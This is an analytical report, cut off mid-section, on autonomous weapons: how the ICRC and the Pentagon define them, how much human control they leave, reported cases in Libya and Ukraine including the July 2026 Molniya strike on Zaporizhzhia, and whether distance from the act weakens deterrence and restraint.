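# Autonomous Weapons, Surprise Attack and the Stability of Deterrence

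## What is an autonomous weapon, and which human steps does it replace?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The category includes land mines, the radar-guided guns that warships use against incoming missiles, and some drones that circle an area until their sensors detect a target. Armed forces have had the simpler kinds for generations. Most of the current debate is about the newer kinds, which can travel far from the people who launched them and search for targets as they go.

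Much of that argument concerns the laws of war, especially whether software can tell a soldier from a civilian. Strategists worry instead that attacks might become easier to begin and harder to trace if a leader can order one and leave the choice of target, time and place to a machine. The threats that normally restrain states might then become less effective. Whether they are right depends on which parts of an attack the machine takes over, and it takes over less than the word "autonomous" suggests.

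### The chain of action

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (CNAS 2021). Military writers call this the "detect-to-engage sequence" or the "kill chain". It begins with detection, when somebody has already decided to attack, so it starts too late to show how wars start.

A fuller chain of action has seven steps. The first three are deciding to attack, planning the attack (what kind of target, where, with what and within which limits), and launching, which means sending out the weapon or the soldier who carries it. The next three are searching for targets, selecting a particular one and striking it. The seventh step, calling off the attack, has no fixed place in the order and remains possible as long as someone can still reach the weapon.

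With a rifle, people carry out all of these steps. A commander decides and plans, a patrol goes out, and a soldier looks for the enemy, picks one person and pulls the trigger. The soldier can call off the shot at any point before pulling the trigger, after which the bullet travels where the rifle was aimed.

A remotely piloted drone keeps its operator away from the target, but people still perform every step. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes operators who depend on a continuous link to fly the drone, navigate, identify the target and fire. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike involves a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. That comes to three to six people for one hit by a first-person-view drone,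 a small craft that its pilot steers through an onboard camera. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most such drones fall or drift off course.

Last-mile autonomy is a partial remedy for losing the link between pilot and drone. The pilot still finds and marks the target, and software then steers the drone through the final part of the attack, with or without a link. A person has therefore chosen the specific target, but may lose the chance to call off the attack. If the link drops after the software has locked on to a vehicle, nobody can stop the drone when an ambulance pulls up alongside.

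With an autonomous weapon, the crew decides to attack, plans the attack and launches the weapon. The plan must also include a target profile, which is a description of the kind of thing to hit. The weapon then searches for, selects and strikes targets itself.

| Step | Rifle | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with last-mile autonomy | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to attack | Person | Person | Person | Person |
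| Planning | Person | Person | Person | Person, including the target profile |
| Launching | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Searching | Person | Person, over the link | Person, over the link | Machine |
| Selecting a target | Person | Person | Person | Machine, within the profile |
| Striking | Person | Person | Machine steers the final approach | Machine |
| Calling off | Person, until the shot | Person, while the link holds | Person, while the link holds | Person, if a link and a supervisor exist |

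### Two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines them as systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The paper explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of their surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals. The weapon selects a target by matching these readings to a generalised profile that people wrote beforehand, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and then strikes.

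The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the definition still refers to human intervention.

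The Department of Defense's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is more useful than the headline definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a missile against a particular column has selected the target, even if the missile homes in by itself. If the operator instead sends a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model, the machine selects the target. Weapons with only last-mile autonomy are therefore semi-autonomous. The ICRC also holds that locking on to a target someone has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous.

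The two definitions differ on borderline cases. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them. The ICRC also lists sensor-fused munitions, which drop over an area and fire at vehicles their sensors detect. Under the Pentagon's definition, these could well count as semi-autonomous if the operator had selected the specific column of vehicles to attack.

The American directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new public text. CSIS wants the update to cover targeting software as well as drones and munitions. It argues that the directive's test concerns who selects the target, and that software which fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets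 to whole fleets increasingly does the selecting. The ICRC, by contrast, sets aside software that only helps people to decide. The dispute matters a good deal for which systems go through official review, but less for the chain of action. If a program picks the target and a drone hits it without anyone's approval, no person performed the selecting step, whether the program ran on the drone or on a distant server.

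### What the user does not know

A person who activates such a weapon knows what kind of target it will attack but, in the words of the ICRC, "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the precise timing or location of the strike. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC explains that this is because the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike, and the user cannot foresee everything that will appear in them (ICRC, 2026).

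How much the user knows about the target, time and place of an attack varies widely between weapons. A person who lays a mine knows to the metre where it will explode, but not when or whom it will hit. The crew of a warship that switches its defensive gun to automatic knows roughly what the gun will shoot at and where, but not when. The user of a drone that searches a wide area over several hours may not know the target, the time or the place. Planners can reduce this uncertainty by setting a smaller area, a shorter time or a stricter target profile, but the user still does not know which particular target the weapon will attack. The Department of Defense requires the weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input.

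### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes a person's role by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking targets. A person in the loop must approve each strike, so nothing fires if the operator falls asleep. A person on the loop can only watch and stop a strike, so if the operator falls asleep, the weapon strikes whatever fits its target profile. A person out of the loop can do neither, so it makes no difference whether the operator is awake.

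Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the directive calls "operator-supervised" weapons. An operator-supervised weapon is still autonomous because it needs no approval to strike, although its operator can step in. According to the ICRC, an operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time today.

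The Pentagon's categories differ slightly from the loop terms because they depend on who selected the target, while the loop terms also depend on who can intervene afterwards. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, yet there may be no way to stop it after launch. A weapon's position in the loop can also change. A drone whose supervisor can abort the attack stops being on-the-loop if someone jams the signal. It may then return, crash or carry on unsupervised, depending on how it was designed.

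### Autonomy without AI

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. A pressure mine has a sensor (the plate) and a target profile (anything above a certain weight), and it explodes when something matches that profile. The person who laid it may be hundreds of kilometres away or dead. Few weapons leave humans further out of the loop, and the technology is very old. The ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and puts them in the same class as the close-in guns that protect ships and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks. Fairly simple rules about an incoming object's speed and heading can be enough for these defensive systems.

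Many weapons that use AI are not autonomous. A drone may use AI to navigate without satellite signals, or to highlight vehicles on the pilot's screen, while the pilot still chooses the target. AI widens the range of target profiles a weapon can use. A pressure plate registers little besides weight, and it works only when the victim comes to it. With image recognition, a maker can define the target as a kind of truck or a human figure, and the weapon can go out and search for one.

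### What people still do

People still carry out many of the steps in an attack with an autonomous weapon. They build the weapon, write the target profile, choose the area and time, and launch. The ICRC objects to saying that weapons make "decisions" because a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Target selection is also partly human, since the machine finds specific targets within a class that people have defined. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows much of that judgment to come before launch.

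So an autonomous weapon removes the attacker from only the later steps of the chain. A president who sends a thousand autonomous drones against a neighbour's airfields has decided to attack, just as one who sends bombers has. But the drones have no pilot who might see something unexpected on the way and turn back, and the last human act may come hours before the strike. It is therefore wrong to treat the machine as the one that starts the war, or to treat it as just another missile.

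### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the would-be attacker expect failure or punishment. Air defences and buried command posts make failure more likely, and missiles that can reach the attacker's territory threaten punishment. Both kinds of deterrence require a person who weighs the costs before acting and believes the threat. For a threat of punishment to work, the attacker must also expect the victim to know who attacked.

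A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. Typical targets are missiles in silos, bombers on the runway, submarines in port, and the radars and headquarters used to direct a counterattack. Bombing a city is not a first strike in this sense, because it leaves the opponent's means of retaliation intact.

Second-strike capability means forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. States get it by hiding weapons (submarines at sea, missiles on trucks), protecting them under concrete, or owning more than an enemy could destroy at once. If both sides have it, and both know it, a surprise attack cannot disarm either of them.

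Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by attacking first during a crisis. It depends heavily on the weapons each side has. Suppose that two states each keep 100 missiles in 100 silos, and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all its missiles destroys 50 silos and has none left, while the other side still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Each government then has reason to fear that the other will shoot first, and so a reason to shoot first itself, even if both have the same intentions as in the first case. Strategists use the term "preemptive attack" for an attack that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack.

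## How much do weapons in use today decide for themselves?

Armies could buy weapons that pick their own targets long before the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It flies to an area, circles until its sensor picks up an air-defence radar, and dives on it. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The crew knows that a Harpy will hit a radar, but not which one or when. It has caused less alarm than newer drones, probably because very few other things transmit like a radar.

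Some munitions do much the same with images. David Sharp, a military analyst, described the method in The Insider's *США и РФ выступают против ограничений автономного оружия*. The crew loads images of certain types of target before the mission, and the munition compares them with what its sensors detect in flight and attacks when it finds a match. Sharp said such munitions have existed for a long time and are in use in Ukraine. Nobody disputes that weapons can select targets, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone has let one select and attack people, and how often.

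### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first claim of this kind to get wide attention came from the United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel described fighting in March 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled much of the east. It called the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, a lethal autonomous weapon.

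According to the press account in the AI Incident Database, the panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down the retreating fighters. The "or" means that remotely piloted drones could have done all of the hunting. In another sentence, which Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* quotes, the panel wrote "and" instead. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. That describes how the weapons were set up, but does not show that a particular Kargu-2 found and attacked a particular person with nobody in control. The panel also did not say whether anyone was hurt.

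The panel had stronger evidence about arms trafficking, which it was its job to investigate. Its list of embargo violations (United Nations, 2021) includes a Harpy, as well as the Kargu-2, which it lists as transferred by Turkey to the Tripoli side. There is therefore good evidence that weapons capable of selecting targets reached Libya, but the evidence about what the Kargu-2 did there is weak. The frequent claim that it was the first autonomous weapon to kill a person goes well beyond what the panel established.

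### Why jamming led to last-mile autonomy

In Ukraine, the push towards autonomy came from unreliable radio links. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that both armies jam signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. The link is often worst at the end of the flight, because jammers tend to sit close to the things worth attacking, and a drone descending towards a vehicle can lose its signal behind a hill or a row of trees even without a jammer.

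One solution to jamming is to protect the link between the pilot and the drone. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. In 2025 it also began to use mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. It relied on these more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. These methods keep a pilot in control until impact.

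The other solution is last-mile autonomy, which leaves the final seconds to software so that the weapon depends less on the link. Ukraine put more effort into this approach. A deputy defence minister said in 2024 that the armed forces were receiving several dozen domestic AI systems, and Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use last-mile autonomy routinely.

How well AI guidance works is less certain. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that the number of successful strikes using it had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, the scale of the increase is unclear, and a count of successes doesn't show how often the software failed. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that sells a target-lock add-on, says its product raises hit rates two to five times, but the firm has a commercial interest in that figure.

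The ministry also held trials in September. To pass, a drone had to find a moving vehicle with light armour, lock on to it from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human decides when to use the technology, but that doesn't guarantee that a human chooses the target. The test requirement could fit a pilot who points the drone at a marked tank before letting go of the controls, or one who lets go over a road and leaves the software to find a tank by itself.

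Other Ukrainian statements are clearer. When the ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones in June, it said that the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then does the rest (Outlook India, 2026). In 2025 a deputy defence minister told the BBC that the final decision should rest with a human (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

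Outside assessments from that period agree. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found real progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher behind that work and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine.

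With last-mile autonomy, the pilot still needs a working link until marking the target, so a wide enough belt of jamming defeats the drone before the software can take over. A drone that selects its own target needs no link and gives off no control signal that could lead the enemy to its operator.

### A Ukrainian test that may have killed soldiers

A Ukrainian company may have taken that step before Bondar spoke. In an interview published by *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, described a trial two years earlier in which drones in what he called "Terminator mode" attacked whatever they found in a given area of the front line. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice of *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) calls him a senior figure in the country's defence industry. The company has not repeated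 the trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the trial, reporting that ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. It treats the deaths as established. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the trial near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and more cautiously adds "if confirmed".

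The caution seems right. The story comes from a man who makes drones, and he told it two years after the event. He also told *New Scientist* that there was no connection to the drones and no video from them, so they could not have shown anyone whom they hit. Another aircraft might have watched the field, or a patrol might have gone there later, but no evidence from either has become public. The trial may well have happened as he describes, but for now it is a claim by one participant.

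### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

A Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left much better evidence. *The New York Times* published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, based on the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators.

The attack was apparently part of a longer series of tests. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advised Ukraine's defence minister, described a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, that hit a Ukrainian installation. It had no control antenna and carried only a camera and a computer, a setup he had previously seen on just one other Russian model. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes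 his warning that a drone detector "no longer saves you", since such detectors listen for radio signals. He also said that both countries were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

On 6 July about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. They transmitted nothing and had no radio link to their operators. The operators had chosen the petrol station as the destination, but as one drone approached, its software chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed and hit an apartment building instead, close to where people had taken shelter.

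Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. The first official reports gave a toll of two dead and nine injured.

Meduza explains why the investigators concluded that no person had picked the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The wreckage contained a small commercial Nvidia computer whose contents were not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. They also found code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

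Of this evidence, only the recognition code suggests that the drone was searching for something when it arrived. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering, but nobody steers a cruise missile on a fixed route either, and its crew has chosen the exact point of impact. The terrain images fit a fixed route just as well. The claim that the drone was searching for the propane tanks is still an inference from the code and the setting, because it hit neither the tanks nor the station.

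Ukrainian officials say they examined the drone that killed the three people. The reporters saw the largely intact wreckage of two others that had failed to explode, and photographed the computers inside. Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Ukrainian investigators, whose country is at war with Russia, but the intact drones and photographs make it considerably stronger than an allegation alone.

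It is also debatable whether the drone counts as having selected its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes operators who directed the drone towards a specific petrol station. If so, one could argue that, under the Pentagon's directive, people selected the target and software only chose which part of it to hit. In Hindustan Times' account, the operators picked only an area, and the drone selected the target itself by searching there for a kind of object it had learned to recognise. The Hindustan Times account fits the recognition code better, but the case is closer to the border than "fully autonomous" suggests, because the operators knew the place to within a few hundred metres and the time fairly closely. They did not know which object the drone would hit, and they could not call off the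 attack after launch.

The choice of a civilian site was not necessarily a machine's mistake either. *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, states that the software had been trained on various civilian targets, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. If so, people decided in advance that such places were worth attacking. The drone then failed to hit the target it had selected, which also happens with piloted drones.

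Bondar told *The New York Times* that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian casualties. Her judgement covers only civilians, so it leaves open whether soldiers died earlier in Kokhanovskyy's trial. It is also limited to Russian drones and to documented cases, meaning those in which somebody recovered evidence of how the weapon worked. Mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, have killed civilians for generations without anyone choosing the victims. The Zaporizhzhia strike was new in that the weapon flew to a city and apparently searched for something to hit.

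The use of these drones has probably grown since. In October Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, said that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of these Molniya drones every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports his claim but gives no independent count. He said the drones can navigate by landmarks and identify targets, but this does not mean that every drone selected a target on every flight. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August.

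### American jets and Chinese swarms

There is less evidence of autonomous targeting in the most expensive uncrewed aircraft than in the cheap Molniya. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two competing designs into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It wants more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter.

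These jets can do much of their own flying. In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in the air, and the Air Force said that the jet's software carried them out in real time. The software worked out how to fly the jet, but nothing in the demonstration showed it choosing targets. The Air Force described the first two aircraft it received for experiments as semi-autonomous, which under Pentagon policy would mean that an operator selects the targets.

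China's demonstrations can also lead people to confuse the number of drones with how independently they act. In January the state broadcaster CCTV showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones. A researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology said that an algorithm let them plan their own flight paths when an enemy jammed them. Nobody outside China has verified this. If it is true, the drones must fly largely by themselves, since one person cannot steer 200 aircraft. They might also coordinate with one another as a swarm, but launching many drones at once doesn't prove that. Neither the number of drones nor the route planning shows whether the soldier or the drones pick the targets. One soldier could assign a target to each group of drones, or tell all of them to attack any vehicle in a valley.

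Chinese footage of robots with guns on their backs proves even less. Spider's Web's *Robot-żołnierz nie musi nienawidzić. Wystarczy, że prawidłowo wykona rozkaz* (2026) points out that a gun on a four-legged robot does not show that its software is allowed to choose whom to shoot. It also describes a September 2026 Reuters review of more than a hundred Chinese procurement notices, patents and research papers. One paper modelled people and robots storming a building together, with equipment that its authors expected in five to ten years, but did not explain who would decide to fire. Reuters found no evidence that an armed humanoid robot was serving in an operational Chinese unit.

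A Swedish test is more informative than either country's displays. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a drone in the test selected and struck a target itself, but relied on a map that people had drawn. People therefore still set limits in advance.

### Why wreckage seldom settles the matter

A drone with last-mile autonomy and one that selects its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and so look the same in a photograph taken in flight. They differ in their software and in what the operator did before the strike.

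Even examining a complete aircraft may not tell an inspector how it will behave later that day, because its software can change. The YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air, and the Air Force can load new tactics as a software update. This is a serious obstacle to any treaty that would permit one kind of drone and ban the other.

After an attack, investigators can examine only what survives the explosion. If they can recover and read the computer, they may learn what the software could recognise, but not what the operator did. A drone that can search for trucks by itself may have attacked a particular truck because a pilot marked it first. An antenna in the wreckage does not prove that anyone was using it. Sharp makes a related point about strikes on civilian sites, where outsiders cannot know whether the system made an error or attacked what its users told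 it to attack.

The people who know how much a weapon decides for itself have their own reasons for what they disclose. A manufacturer may exaggerate a drone's independence to sell it, and a government that has promised human control may play it down. The victim of an attack gains sympathy by describing the enemy's weapon as a machine that kills on its own. The number of documented cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of real ones, which could be higher or lower.

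The Zaporizhzhia case was documented partly by luck, because some drones failed to explode and their owners had not encrypted the computers. If the computers had been encrypted, investigators would have known only that the drones had a camera and a processor but no antenna. They could not have ruled out that the drones were flying a fixed route to a point that a person had chosen.

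## Does distance from the act make leaders and soldiers readier to attack?

The person who decides to use an autonomous weapon may be far away when it strikes, and may have launched it hours earlier. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI, Miles Brundage and colleagues listed "attacks further removed in time and space" among the dangers. They expected this distance to affect people's motives as well as their methods. Someone who feels less empathy for the victim and expects less trauma afterwards may be more willing to attack.

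"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the danger with an invented assassination. Late one night, a cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's own enters the ministry's car park and follows two of the ministry's robots into a lift. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors until it detects the finance minister, then heads for her and explodes. The police trace the robot to the shop that sold it, but the buyer had paid cash.

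The buyer in this story is in no danger, has plenty of time to leave town and never has to watch the minister die. A parcel bomb can give an attacker the same advantages without any autonomy, although it can't search for its target.

### Four kinds of distance

The oldest kind of distance is physical distance that keeps the attacker safe. Archers and gunners have always tried to hit enemies who could not hit back, and the pilot of a long-range drone may already sit on another continent. Autonomy adds some safety for the crews of short-range drones, whose radio signals can reveal their position to the enemy.

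A drone pilot with a working link can call off a strike until the last seconds, but an autonomous weapon may hit something long after its crew launched it. This delay between launch and strike helps an attacker who wants to escape. It may worry a president, because the weapon could strike after the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire.

Psychological distance depends on how much of the killing the attacker sees and feels, not just on physical distance. A gunner twenty kilometres from the target may never see the people the shell hits, while a drone operator on the other side of the world may watch a man for days, kill him and then see the body on the screen.

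Political distance separates a leader from the domestic consequences of a war. If no soldiers are in danger, there are no military funerals and probably fewer awkward questions in parliament. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already give leaders this distance.

E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* describes autonomous weapons as an extreme version of remote warfare, and much of the evidence on distance comes from remote warfare. That evidence is useful where autonomy only gives an attacker more of what remote control already provides, but it is a poor basis for predicting what happens when nobody watches the strike.

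### Killing without watching

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* bases its psychological claim on the experience of drone crews. It argues that even these operators, who still watch their targets and "pull the trigger", frequently develop post-traumatic stress, so no longer having to do either could have a large effect on an attacker's willingness to attack.

Post-traumatic stress disorder is probably not frequent among drone operators. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that about 4 per cent had symptoms that met the criteria for the disorder. They compared this with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. But some drone crews do suffer, so even great physical distance doesn't fully protect people who have to watch.

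This is weak evidence that attacks would become more frequent. Crews who are distressed after a strike may not have been reluctant beforehand, and they may carry on despite the distress. The experience of drone crews also can't show what happens when nobody watches, because their job is to watch.

Experiments on delegation come closer to the use of autonomous weapons, although the harm in them is much milder. In a series that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants rolled dice and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when they handed the reporting to a machine and set it only a general goal between accuracy and profit. Honesty fell much less when participants had to write explicit rules for the machine.

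The result suggests that people will let a machine do something they would not do themselves, especially if they never have to tell it explicitly to do so. The people who write a target profile do give explicit instructions to some extent. More importantly, cheating an experimenter out of a little money is very different from killing a person. The experiments make the psychological claim more plausible, but they can't show how large the effect would be in war.

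The effect would also differ between leaders and soldiers. A president who orders an air raid is equally far from the victims whether pilots or software fly the aircraft. Psychological distance matters more further down the chain of command, where people have sometimes refused orders, hesitated or aimed to miss. With autonomous weapons, a leader needs the cooperation of fewer such people. This is an inference, but it suggests that autonomy reduces that need more than remote control does, because a remotely piloted drone still needs somebody willing to guide it to each victim.

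### Who answers for the machine's mistakes?

People may also be readier to attack if they expect nobody to blame them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the general problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) summarises his argument, which concerns machines that learn from their surroundings while they operate. Such machines will inevitably make mistakes as they learn. Neither the developer nor the user can foresee a particular mistake, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Matthias concludes that society must either accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm, or give up the machines and their benefits.

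The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this kind of reasoning to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon committing what would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and asked who could fairly be held responsible. The programmers could not predict what the weapon would do, and if they had warned the army of this, the army accepted the risk. The commander ordered the weapon into action but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for its deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

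The usual reply is that whoever deploys the weapon remains answerable. Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, argues that the user of an autonomous weapon always performs the attack in the legal sense, even if the weapon hits an unintended target. She also argues that what the weapon does counts as an act of the state whose forces use it. Otherwise, she warns, it could become impossible to establish that a state had broken the laws of war.

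This reply addresses only the act, and a conviction for a war crime normally also requires a guilty state of mind. Gaeta notes other lawyers' point that a user who could not foresee what the weapon would do may lack the intent that some war crimes require. Programmers are also hard to prosecute, because their work is usually done in peacetime and has no link to a particular conflict. Some lawyers think a programmer who could foresee the risk of a crime might still be liable.

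So probably no individual is responsible when the weapon makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. But an officer who sends a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it cannot recognise civilians can foresee that it may kill them, and is responsible if it does. A leader is also responsible for the decision to go to war, whichever targets the weapons pick.

Deterrence depends even less on the guilt of individuals. A government can retaliate without working out whether the programmer or the commander was at fault, provided it knows which state attacked. The chance of getting caught may matter more to a soldier or officer than philosophical questions about responsibility. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that fewer people on the battlefield means fewer people who can report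 a war crime.

### Wars that risk no soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry mainly that if machines replace soldiers, fewer people on the attacking side will die, so leaders will lose less support at home when they go to war. A strong state could then attack a weak one with less domestic opposition. Well-matched states might start more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war.

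This argument implies that better weapons make the problem worse. Even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians in each war than soldiers do, they might lead to enough additional wars to outweigh that gain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect some weaker states to turn to terrorism and assassination, since they could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops. The researchers want armies to keep a meaningful number of people on the battlefield alongside the machines. An attacker would then still have to risk its own soldiers' lives, but it is hard to imagine a government giving soldiers' families that reason for sending them.

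Simmons-Edler and colleagues make an argument but did not test it with an experiment. They cite an Ipsos poll in which about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country where a majority supported them. But voters who oppose these weapons can still object less to a war in which no compatriots die.

The argument depends on the absence of soldiers. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers away from the fighting, so experiments about them are a reasonable test of the argument. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans and found that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on their support for military action.

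*Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019) is the doctoral dissertation of Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron. In one experiment, he asked military officers and members of the American public whether they would launch an operation against a rogue state, varying whether a drone, a crewed aircraft or ground troops would carry it out. In a second experiment, with the public only, he measured how strongly people approved of an operation and also varied its chance of success.

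Other things being equal, both officers and the public were more willing to support missions by drones, partly because these put fewer Americans at risk. But the public preferred crewed aircraft or ground troops with a good chance of success to drones with a poor one. This limits the political argument for now, because a leader who wants to occupy a province still needs soldiers to hold it.

There are signs of the same effect outside the laboratory. Lin-Greenberg describes an Iranian drone that Pakistan shot down deep inside Pakistani airspace in June 2017, one of several such intrusions that year. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but had rarely violated that airspace before, and it had spent the decade building up its drone fleet. He says only that the drones may have made the difference, and Iran could have had other reasons to want more intelligence about its neighbour. In a more serious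 example from E-International Relations, access to armed drones seems to have led some states to treat targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, a considerable change from earlier understandings.

All this evidence concerns aircraft with human operators. Autonomy could extend the effect by reducing the number of operators. If software did most of a drone crew's work, a government could attack on a much larger scale without training more crews or risking their lives. It could also attack without sending people into places where jamming would stop a remotely piloted drone.

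However, a leader who replaces pilots with software may still risk heavy losses at home if the other side can bomb cities or power stations. The political argument is therefore strongest when the victim cannot hit back, and deterrence was already weakest in those cases.

### When the other side shoots down a machine

Distance can also restrain leaders, because a government that has lost a machine may have less reason to retaliate than one that has lost a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria.

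In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) compared incidents that differed only in the aircraft involved. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which played the wargame at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to propose a response to a crisis.

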